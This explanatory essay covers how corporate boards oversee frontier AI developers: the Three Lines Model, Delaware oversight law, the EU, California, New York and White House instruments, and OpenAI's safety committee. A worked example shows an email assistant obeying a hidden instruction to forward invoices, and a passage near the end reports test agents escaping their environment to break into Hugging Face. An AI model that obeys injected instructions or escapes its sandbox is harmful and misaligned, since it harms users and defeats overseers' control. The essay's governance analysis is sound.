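# How boards can oversee what frontier AI developers release, say in public and distribute

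## What is there for a board to oversee?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing the company and appoints its chief executive. Much of a developer's work is internal, but the public sees its products, its statements about its models, and the channels through which it distributes them. The board oversees these with the help of the risk and audit staff who report to it. This is difficult mainly because directors can see so little for themselves.

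### What a board does

A company's managers run it, and its board oversees them. Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm that each year surveys the boards of the large listed US companies in the S&P 500, says a board's purpose is to oversee and advise management, guide long-term strategy, plan for the chief executive's succession and oversee how the company limits its risks. In practice, the directors choose a chief executive, hand over authority and money, decide how much risk to accept, and then read the reports they receive. They also owe the company legal duties, including one under Delaware law to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to act on warnings.

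A board's strongest power is to remove the chief executive. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) gives the example of a board replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit ahead of safety. He adds that a board can block a strategic partnership, such as one with a military, or change how the company governs risk. Removal is a blunt tool, though, and it works badly without a successor in view. In Spencer Stuart's survey of directors who chair nominating and governance committees, 84% said their board had a formal emergency plan or had picked an interim successor, while 69% spent ten hours a year or less on succession. Most of these boards could fill the job immediately, but far fewer can have thought hard about a permanent successor.

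A board can also reserve particular decisions for itself. An AI developer's directors could, for example, require their own vote before any model above a certain level of capability is released, and leave all other releases to management. That would be a launch gate, a point at which a release cannot go ahead until a named person or body approves it. Boards can choose how many such decisions to reserve, and they differ a good deal in how closely they are involved in operations.

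Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors with a defined task. The usual three cover audit, executive pay, and director nominations combined with governance. Morrison (2025), in *S&P 500 Board Practices Benchmarking*, reports that 71% of S&P 500 boards now have more than those three, and that the average is 4.1. According to Spencer Stuart, these boards had no committees for technology, cybersecurity, safety or risk twenty-five years ago. A safety committee at an AI developer is therefore a fairly new kind of committee, with less established practice to follow than an audit committee has.

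About 86% of S&P 500 directors are independent, meaning they are not employees and have no material tie to the company. Independence makes it easier for them to say no to a chief executive, but it also means they work elsewhere. *The Three Lines Model*, a 2020 paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for people who check companies' controls from within, describes directors as "meeting a few times a year while doing other jobs". Davis Polk's *Benchmarking Against the Spencer Stuart S&P 500 Board Practices Report*, an undated law-firm digest of the survey, put the average at eight meetings a year, with most boards holding six to nine. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* gives a range from two to nearly thirty. A merger, an investigation or a sudden departure can push a board towards the top of that range.

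These figures describe large listed companies, so they fit Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta well enough but are only a rough guide to privately held developers.

### Who tells the board what is going on

Directors are seldom present, so someone has to be there on their behalf. The usual arrangement is the Three Lines Model, which divides risk management among the people who take risks, the people who challenge them, and the people who check both groups.

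Suppose a developer wants its assistant to read and answer a user's email. The product team, the "first line" in the three lines model, builds the feature and owns its risks. For example, a stranger could send a message with a buried instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the assistant could obey. The product team writes a filter to catch these messages. A separate safety-risk team, the "second line", attacks the filter, disputes test results that look generous, and advises on what would make the feature safe enough. Internal audit, the "third line", checks whether the risk team tested the version that was released, whether anybody overruled its objections, and whether the summary in the directors' papers matches the test records. Internal audit reports to the board, normally through the audit committee, and the board hires and fires its head.

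A safety-risk team that sets the limits or decides what counts as safe enough is making management's decisions. Its leader may report straight to the directors, as some financial regulators require of chief risk officers, but the IIA's position paper held that such a team is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting lines. At an AI developer, the people who know most about dangerous capabilities tend to be the ones who design the tests and set the thresholds, so a board needs someone else to check their judgement, even if it is excellent.

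The IIA revised its Three Lines Model on July 8, 2026. Its *Statements of Position* page names the board as the new text's primary audience, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure survives. In its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and general counsel, asked the IIA to make clear that the model creates no obligations for boards and is not a checklist for judging them. It singled out a line that had boards determining "what level and combination of assurance and advice is needed", which it thought described a more active role than boards usually play. The society's members would have to explain any departure from a benchmark, so its worry is unsurprising. The society is right that the model describes roles and binds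 nobody.

Nobody really knows how well the model works, though it is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Yet he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The existing evidence concerns only internal audit, and some of it is weak. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals, for example, found only that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Banks adopted the model widely, and critics say it failed there in several ways. Product staff earned more by taking risks than by reducing them. Risk staff sat too close to the people they were meant to challenge, or lacked the skill to challenge them. And because there were several layers of checking, each layer could assume that another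 had done the work.

Schuett still thinks AI companies should adopt it, and acknowledges that his case rests on plausibility. When he wrote, the big technology companies had internal audit departments that often neglected AI's risks to society, and smaller research laboratories usually had no such department. He also noticed that safety, ethics and policy teams, the natural candidates to challenge a product team, rarely saw risk management as their responsibility.

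### Deployment, statements and channels

User-facing deployment means making a model or feature available to people outside the company, and it includes later changes to how the model behaves. It covers releasing a new model, adding a feature to an old one, and putting a model into a product people already use, as Google did when it added its speech model WaveNet to Google Assistant. Other changes are harder for outsiders to spot. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or make a behaviour update by training the model a little further and serving the result under the old name. Either may change what millions of people get from the product without a launch date or an announcement.

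A public statement is anything that the company or its officers publish about its models. Formal statements include system cards, which report a model's tests and known risks, and safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards they trigger. Benchmark scores, scientific claims and incident notices also count, as does an informal post by the chief executive, which may have more readers than the system card. Schuett suggests system cards as one way of reporting to the board, so a mistake in one can mislead both the directors and the public.

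A distribution channel is the route by which a model reaches its users. The developer controls nearly everything in its own app, including the prompt, the filters, the version and the ability to switch the model off. An API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model) gives part of that control to customers, who write their own prompts and build their own products on top. A cloud reseller or a social network adds another company, with its own contracts and timetable. The developer has the least control over downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can copy, alter and run on their own machines. Schuett lists API access among the ways to reduce misuse, because a developer can refuse requests that pass through its own servers but never sees those sent to a copy of the weights.

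### One release, followed all the way

In the email assistant example, the risk team sends the assistant a hundred messages with hidden instructions before launch, and the filter stops 98. The company publishes that figure in a system card, and the chief executive posts that people can now safely hand over their inbox. On launch day the figure is accurate for the app, but the post already overstates the assistant's safety, since two of the hundred attacks got through.

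The developer releases the same model through its API that afternoon. The filter is part of the app, not the model, so API customers don't have it. Nobody has lied or changed the model, but the 98% figure describes a product that these customers never received. The app team assumed the API team had its own filter, and the API team assumed the model had passed its tests. Schuett calls this a gap in risk coverage. He suspects that such gaps are behind some publicly recorded AI incidents, but concedes that there are no public data to show it.

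Three weeks later, users complain that the assistant asks for confirmation too often, so the product team edits the system prompt to make it ask less. The assistant now follows some buried instructions that it used to check with the user, and the published figure is out of date for the app as well. The company doesn't publish a new system card because there is no new model. By then a cloud reseller offers the model, and the company has released a smaller version as downloadable weights.

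Then a researcher reports that the assistant has been forwarding invoices. The developer can repair its own app within the hour. API customers have to add a filter themselves, and the reseller will update on its own schedule. The downloaded copies stay as they are because the developer can't recall them. If the developer now publishes a notice that it has fixed the problem, that is true only of its own app, one of the four channels.

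A board could have received honest, favourable reports on this release's product safety, communications and partnerships and still missed the problem, which lay in how the three areas affected one another. A safety claim holds for a particular version, with particular safeguards, in a particular channel, and it can stop being true when any one of those changes. A board therefore has reason to oversee the three areas together and to ask which version and channel each report covers.

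### Why this is hard from a boardroom

Timing is the first obstacle. A board that meets eight times a year has about six and a half weeks between meetings. A developer that adjusts its assistant once a week will have made six changes in that time, and the directors will hear about them afterwards, if at all. They cannot vote on every edit to a system prompt and should not try. But a rule that sends only "new products" to the board would have missed the edit that did the damage in the example. Someone, usually in management, has to decide in advance which changes are big enough to send to the board.

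Developers' knowledge of their own models is also limited. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) lists the particular difficulties of this technology: dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, deployed models are hard to keep from causing harm, models can spread quickly, and the risks are inherently difficult to assess. He notes that researchers dispute how far sudden new abilities are a real property of larger models. Even if the sceptics are right, a completely candid report to the board can be wrong because its writers did not know what the model could do, a problem that a car maker's directors do not normally face.

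Directors may also struggle to question what they read. In 2025, 59% of new S&P 500 directors had experience as chief executives or in finance. The most common industry background was technology and telecommunications, at 16%. Spencer Stuart advises that a company facing disruption from AI may do better with a director who has led a digital transformation than with a specialist in AI. That advice is reasonable for a retailer, but much less convincing for a company whose directors must judge whether a test properly measured a model's ability to help build a weapon.

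The biggest problem is that management controls the evidence. Its staff choose the tests, run them, pick which results matter and write the summary. In 39% of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive also chairs the board that is supposed to oversee him or her. Evidence is also filtered at lower levels. One criticism of the Three Lines Model is that the risk team may not realise it sees only what the product team chooses to show it, in which case the board gets a summary of incomplete evidence. Internal audit exists to get around this, with its own access to staff and records and private sessions with the directors. But the Society for Corporate Governance points out that internal audit commonly reports to the audit committee on substance and to a senior manager on administration, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture it.

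## What do the law and current pledges ask of directors?

Directors who depend on management for evidence still have a legal duty to make sure some of it reaches them. In Delaware, where Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, that duty grew out of lawsuits over contaminated ice cream, aircraft crashes and other disasters unrelated to AI. The AI laws that California and New York have passed since then require developers to disclose a good deal but require very little of their directors. The EU's code of practice and the White House Accord of September 2026 give boards specific tasks, but only at companies that chose to sign.

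### The duty of oversight

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors, wherever its offices are. For xAI that now means Texas, because its owner, SpaceX, moved its incorporation there from Delaware in 2024. But Delaware has by far the most developed case law on oversight, and courts elsewhere often look to it.

The duty goes back to *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid heavily to settle charges over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery (the state's trial court for company disputes) reasoned that directors could be liable for failing to watch their company as well as for their decisions. Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning and settled the test in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. As Vice Chancellor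 Zurn (2021) restated the test in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, directors breach the duty if they set up no system of reporting or controls at all, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of the problems they ought to deal with.

Neither failure is enough unless the directors also acted in bad faith, which here means that they knew they were not doing their job. Simple inattention is not enough. A court that finds bad faith treats the failure as a breach of loyalty, and directors may then have to pay damages out of their own money, because Delaware lets a company's charter waive damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

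Until recently the cases concerned directors, but in the 2023 *McDonald's* decision Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that a company's officers owe the duty of oversight too. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only their own department, but it includes reporting serious warnings to superiors. At an AI developer, a head of safety who learned that a filter had stopped working and kept quiet about it might be in breach, which helps a board that cannot monitor the filter directly. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings that reached them.

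### What was missing at Blue Bell and Boeing

Two cases show what "no system at all" looks like in a company with thousands of employees and a full set of board committees.

The first is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. According to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019), a listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people and led to a recall of all the company's products, which nearly bankrupted it. A shareholder sued the directors. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it in June 2019.

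Blue Bell's management had briefed the board on operations, and the company had nominally complied with food regulations, but the Supreme Court thought neither fact showed that the board had overseen food safety. JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, explained that managers had decided for themselves whether their operational reports would cover food safety. A board cannot leave that choice to managers when the matter is what the court called "essential and mission critical". Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) noted that compliance with regulations does not imply that anyone was monitoring safety at board level.

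The complaint described a board with no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Before the deaths, managers received reports containing warnings. The board's minutes contained no evidence that managers passed these warnings on to directors, though they did pass on favourable information. Selective reporting of this kind is probably the most common way for a board to be misled, because managers can do it without lying.

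Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. New software that pushed the nose down relied on a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots or regulators. Shareholders sued, and Zurn allowed their main claim against the directors to proceed. She decided only whether the complaint could go forward, so the account below is her summary of the shareholders' allegations, which no court has tested at trial.

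Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but focused mostly on financial risk, and it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the aircraft's development and its grounding. A director who retired in 2011 had said the board had no tools for overseeing safety. Employees had no channel for raising safety concerns with the board.

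The opinion is most instructive on the months between the crashes. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the October crash roughly a week later. He treated it as a public relations problem and told them the fleet was safe. The board first held a call about the crash on November 23, and attendance was optional. The crash was first on the formal agenda in December, when the board papers dealt with restoring profitability and efficiency. The audit committee covered it in parts of five-minute slots on supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues. In February the board decided to delay its own investigation, although the press had already reported concerns about the aircraft. The second crash came weeks later. The directors did not set aside time for safety until April, after the regulator had grounded the fleet. They then heard for the first time from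 the executives in charge of engineering and safety at the commercial aircraft division.

The directors replied that they had discussed safety regularly, citing slides that called it an enduring value, a factory visit in June 2018 and updates on the Federal Aviation Administration's long certification review. This did not persuade Zurn. On the facts alleged, the board had followed certification to learn when it could sell the aircraft and how much money to expect. An AI developer's directors could easily do the same. If they hear that a model has passed the tests in its safety framework and the launch date therefore stands, they learn very little about the model beyond its schedule.

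Zurn said that the failings in *Marchand* are not a prescriptive list and that directors have wide discretion to design a system that suits their business. That is correct as law, but I doubt many company lawyers advise their boards to leave out the safeguards that were missing in *Marchand*.

### Why shareholders rarely win

The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, placed the ruling in a series of recent cases in which the Court of Chancery found that independent directors might be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's core risks. Directors could overestimate their risk from these cases. Delaware judges have long called failure of oversight possibly the hardest theory in company law on which to win a judgment, and Zurn repeated that description in the opinion that allowed the Boeing shareholders'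 suit to proceed.

Much of the difficulty is procedural, because the claim belongs to the company and the board would normally decide whether to bring it. To take that decision away from the board, shareholders must set out specific facts showing that a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They cannot infer from the disaster that the controls were bad. Even in *Boeing*, the claim against the company's officers failed because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of pursuing it.

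Shareholders who sue directors over failed oversight must then show bad faith. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) described this as proof that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags. A board whose safety committee meets only twice a year and understands half of what it reads has probably still made a good-faith effort. JD Supra called *Marchand* a rare example of a well-pleaded claim, and Jones Day thought it reinforced the existing duty without greatly changing it.

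The duty is also poorly suited to keeping users safe, because it protects the company and its investors. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the lawsuit concerned the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors lost. Someone harmed by a chatbot may have other claims against the developer but cannot sue its directors for poor oversight. A product that does a little harm to many people, without costing the company much, may never produce a loss worth suing over.

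### Would user safety count as mission critical?

The case for saying yes is fairly good. Zurn's reasoning covered the safety of widely distributed consumer products, which describes a popular chatbot well. Mondaq (2021) notes her point that the board's scrutiny must be more rigorous where a consumer product can cause "material suffering, even short of death". Developers have also started to describe the risk themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. A company that has told investors this would struggle to persuade a judge that the subject was too minor for its board.

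The argument is stronger when the product is most of the business. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Blue Bell in this respect because they sell little besides access to their models. The argument can still apply to a company with other large businesses, as it did to Boeing, which earned about 62% of its revenue from commercial aircraft in 2017. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their directors could more easily argue that an assistant's safety was one risk among many.

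This argument is weakest on regulation, because Blue Bell and Boeing both sold products under detailed safety rules, and Zurn relied on the outside regulation of airplane safety. Delaware's courts are much less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company but found that the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break the law.

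AI developers have operated under few safety laws specific to AI, though ordinary consumer protection and product liability law applies to them. Each new AI statute therefore strengthens the case against an inattentive board, even if the statute doesn't mention directors. Physical harm to users, including self-harm, seems a strong candidate for mission-critical treatment at a company whose main product is a chatbot, while the misdirected invoices in the earlier example seem a weaker one. In either case, the law would require directors to make a real attempt at oversight, but would allow an approach that experts considered poor.

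### What changes at a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the purpose in the charter. Directors of an ordinary company can delay a profitable launch on safety grounds, but they would usually defend the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation can say openly that the delay will cost shareholders money and that they think it is still justified.

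This is mostly a permission. The statute does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. It protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. A board that balanced the same interests and launched early would be equally protected.

Enforcement is also narrow, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance interests. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Users and the general public cannot bring such a claim, although directors must weigh their interests too. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, a long interval given how quickly AI changes. The duty of oversight still applies, and OpenAI's board has further obligations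 under conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached to the company's restructuring.

### The EU code and the state laws

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk. These companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers a company's internal organisation in more detail than any of the American laws discussed here.

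Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The last three correspond closely to the Three Lines Model. Oversight belongs to the "management body in its supervisory function", the EU's term for a board acting as overseer, or to another suitable independent body. A signatory can satisfy the measure by giving oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, and putting monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development, and so would not be monitoring their own work. The chapter also requires signatories to give adequate resources to everyone who holds these responsibilities.

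OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties under the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code concentrates on large-scale harms, so a company could follow the code's governance measures and still pay little attention to everyday harm to users.

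California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The law does not require a board committee or a vote by directors, but the company must follow whatever it publishes. If a developer writes that its board will review certain launches, skipping a review violates the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The drawback is that a cautious legal department will promise as little as it can. The law also bans some misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

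SB 53 has one provision aimed directly at directors. Large developers must give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Boeing's board had no such channel. This may be the statute's most useful provision for directors, because the reports must reach them whether or not management wants them to. But the channel covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act, so an engineer's concern about a careless edit to a system prompt might not qualify.

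New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's approach. It requires developers to publish frameworks and has the attorney general enforce the law. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to deal with frontier developers. Like SB 53, it leaves the design of the board to the company.

### The White House Accord

The most direct instructions to boards come from the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, also called the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which has no legal force. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended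 but did not sign. Both companies resell other developers' models through their clouds, so the Accord leaves out two important distribution channels.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the commitments at length. They form four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
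2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer is more demanding than it may appear. The committee hears from the outside auditor as well as management, so it has a second source of evidence, and it must also make sure problems are fixed. The Society for Corporate Governance would probably object to much of this, since it was uneasy about much milder language in the Three Lines Model.

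The four layers do not mention consumer harm. The areas they name all concern security, and although the word "like" leaves room for others, a company does not have to add the effect of a chatbot on a distressed teenager. The layers do not cover public statements either. The auditor checks the controls, so a company could pass its audit while its chief executive exaggerated the results. Nor do the layers require a company to publish the audit or its board to vote before a launch, and they do not address resellers or downloadable weights separately. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and, to a large extent, how it is tested.

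The administration set up a task force to see that the Accord is carried out. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. On December 3, it met the companies to agree on dates. According to CNA, a Singaporean news channel, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review its compliance.

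It is a little odd that the auditor arrives a month before the deadline for the standards it will presumably audit against. The wording on boards is also the weakest, since the companies committed to the standards and agreed to hire the auditor but will only aim to have the committee meet. One meeting would satisfy that aim. In *Marchand* and *Boeing*, the courts looked for regular discussion and mandatory reports, so directors who stopped after a January meeting would meet the White House's milestone but do little to improve their legal position.

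Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", and Duball reported that nobody had announced a mechanism for enforcing it. However, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke its public promise. This is plausible for the clearer commitments, such as hiring an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", a word the Accord doesn't define. Duball also noticed that Trump left out the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

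The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about the opposite danger. It argues that the executive branch could punish developers as it pleased, because there are no stated sanctions and no rule on whether a clean audit protects a company. For a new developer that never signed, it tentatively suggests that courts might come to treat the four layers as industry custom, though establishing that would take years of litigation. The signatories themselves accepted that turning the commitments into law over time might make sense.

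In the meantime, the Accord may matter most through Delaware law. If a board committee receives an auditor's reports, it is hard for shareholders to allege that the board had no oversight system at all. But the reports also create a dated record of which directors received warnings. If those directors then do nothing, shareholders have evidence that they ignored a red flag, which such claims usually lack, and so the start of a claim.

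| Instrument | What it asks of the board | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware duty of oversight | Try in good faith to set up a reporting system, monitor it and act on warnings | Yes, for companies incorporated in Delaware | Shareholders suing on the company's behalf |
| Delaware public benefit corporation law | Balance profit, the interests of people affected and the charter's public purpose | Yes, for companies that adopt this form | Shareholders above a minimum holding |
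| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Give a board committee or other independent body oversight of systemic risk | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it binds | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Receive employees' reports of danger each quarter; play any part the published framework assigns | Yes | California's attorney general, for the framework duties |
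| New York RAISE Act | No set board structure; the company publishes its own framework | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | New York's attorney general |
| White House Accord | Designate an independent committee to receive audit reports and see that problems are fixed | No | No designated enforcer; possibly the Federal Trade Commission |

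## Who inside each developer can stop a launch?

None of these instruments specifies who must approve a model before its public release. Each company chooses its own approver, and at most frontier AI developers that is the chief executive or people who report to the chief executive. The main exception is OpenAI, where a committee of the nonprofit board can halt a release. Two state attorneys general made that power a condition of the company's present structure.

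### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's directors still controlled the business. They owed their duties to its mission rather than to investors, so on paper few boards have been freer to put safety ahead of money. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the staff almost no detail. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that his departure put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

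Helen Toner, one of the three, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the legal power to do this. But they used it against someone whom the staff and the main investor preferred to them, and they could not or would not publicly document their complaint about candour. A power to hold back one model for a month is much weaker, but a board can use it without putting the whole company at risk.

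Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying it was satisfied with how OpenAI had rebuilt the board, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. But in an open letter the month before, a group of current and former staff wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The group did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this.

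### From recommending to approving

OpenAI (2024) announced in May that the new board had set up a Safety and Security Committee. The committee had four members and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four, so the chief executive was helping to oversee himself. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and the board gave it authority to delay a release.

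Before OpenAI releases a model, staff now test it for dangerous capabilities under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The advisory group also has a say much earlier, when it approves the accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm ("threat models") that OpenAI uses to set its thresholds. This is according to the framework's text in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development.

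Only the committee is independent of management. The advisory group's members work for the managers whose launch they may advise against, and those managers can overrule them.

### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object on certain conditions. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) sets out California's conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists fewer conditions, which mostly match California's.

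Under both sets of conditions, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would permit the release. This power matters because the framework tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If the committee treated a chatbot's effect on distressed teenagers as a safety matter, it could hold the product back even though no threshold measures that effect.

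California also required the company and the foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt, because a release that needs approval can't go ahead until the committee agrees, whereas to halt a release the committee has to notice a problem and act in time. The memorandum does not define which actions need approval. Releasing a new frontier model surely does, but it is much less clear whether editing a system prompt does. The contract might settle this, but OpenAI does not have to publish it, only give it to the attorney general.

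On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", although directors of a public benefit corporation would normally have to balance such interests. No director can therefore properly argue that a delay would cost too much. Directors can still argue that a delay would be bad for humanity, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits everyone. An executive can say, for example, that patients are waiting for a cure or that a less careful rival will get there first. The rule also applies only after someone classifies a question as one of safety or security, and management usually writes the agenda.

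As a result, the wording of the mission matters more than usual. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of the technology. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, says that OpenAI has dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. The memorandum keeps the version in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere should not alter the directors' duty.

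OpenAI cannot end the memorandum unless the attorney general agrees in writing, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI must notify him before any material change to the committee's authority, but does not need his consent.

So far he has gone to that court on other grounds. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On November 16 the attorney general sued the foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and California's law against unfair business practices. The suit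 also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents but disclosed only 27 to the public. No court has tested these claims. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

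The attack also exposed a limit in the conditions, because it happened during a test and the committee's most explicit power is over releases. The committee oversees development too, so it was entitled to ask how OpenAI ran such tests. But directors who wait for a launch decision before asking will be too late to prevent this kind of accident.

### Did OpenAI separate its boards in time?

As the committee's chair, Kolter must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. He may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives whatever its directors receive, including any additional information on safety. But the papers he reads at those meetings still come largely from management.

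The attorneys general also wanted at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, by late October 2026. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board as a nonvoting observer. California's text requires a "current" director, which a strict reader could take to mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware's requires only two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board. The *Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though its writers had good reason to object. Neither attorney general seems to have confirmed this publicly.

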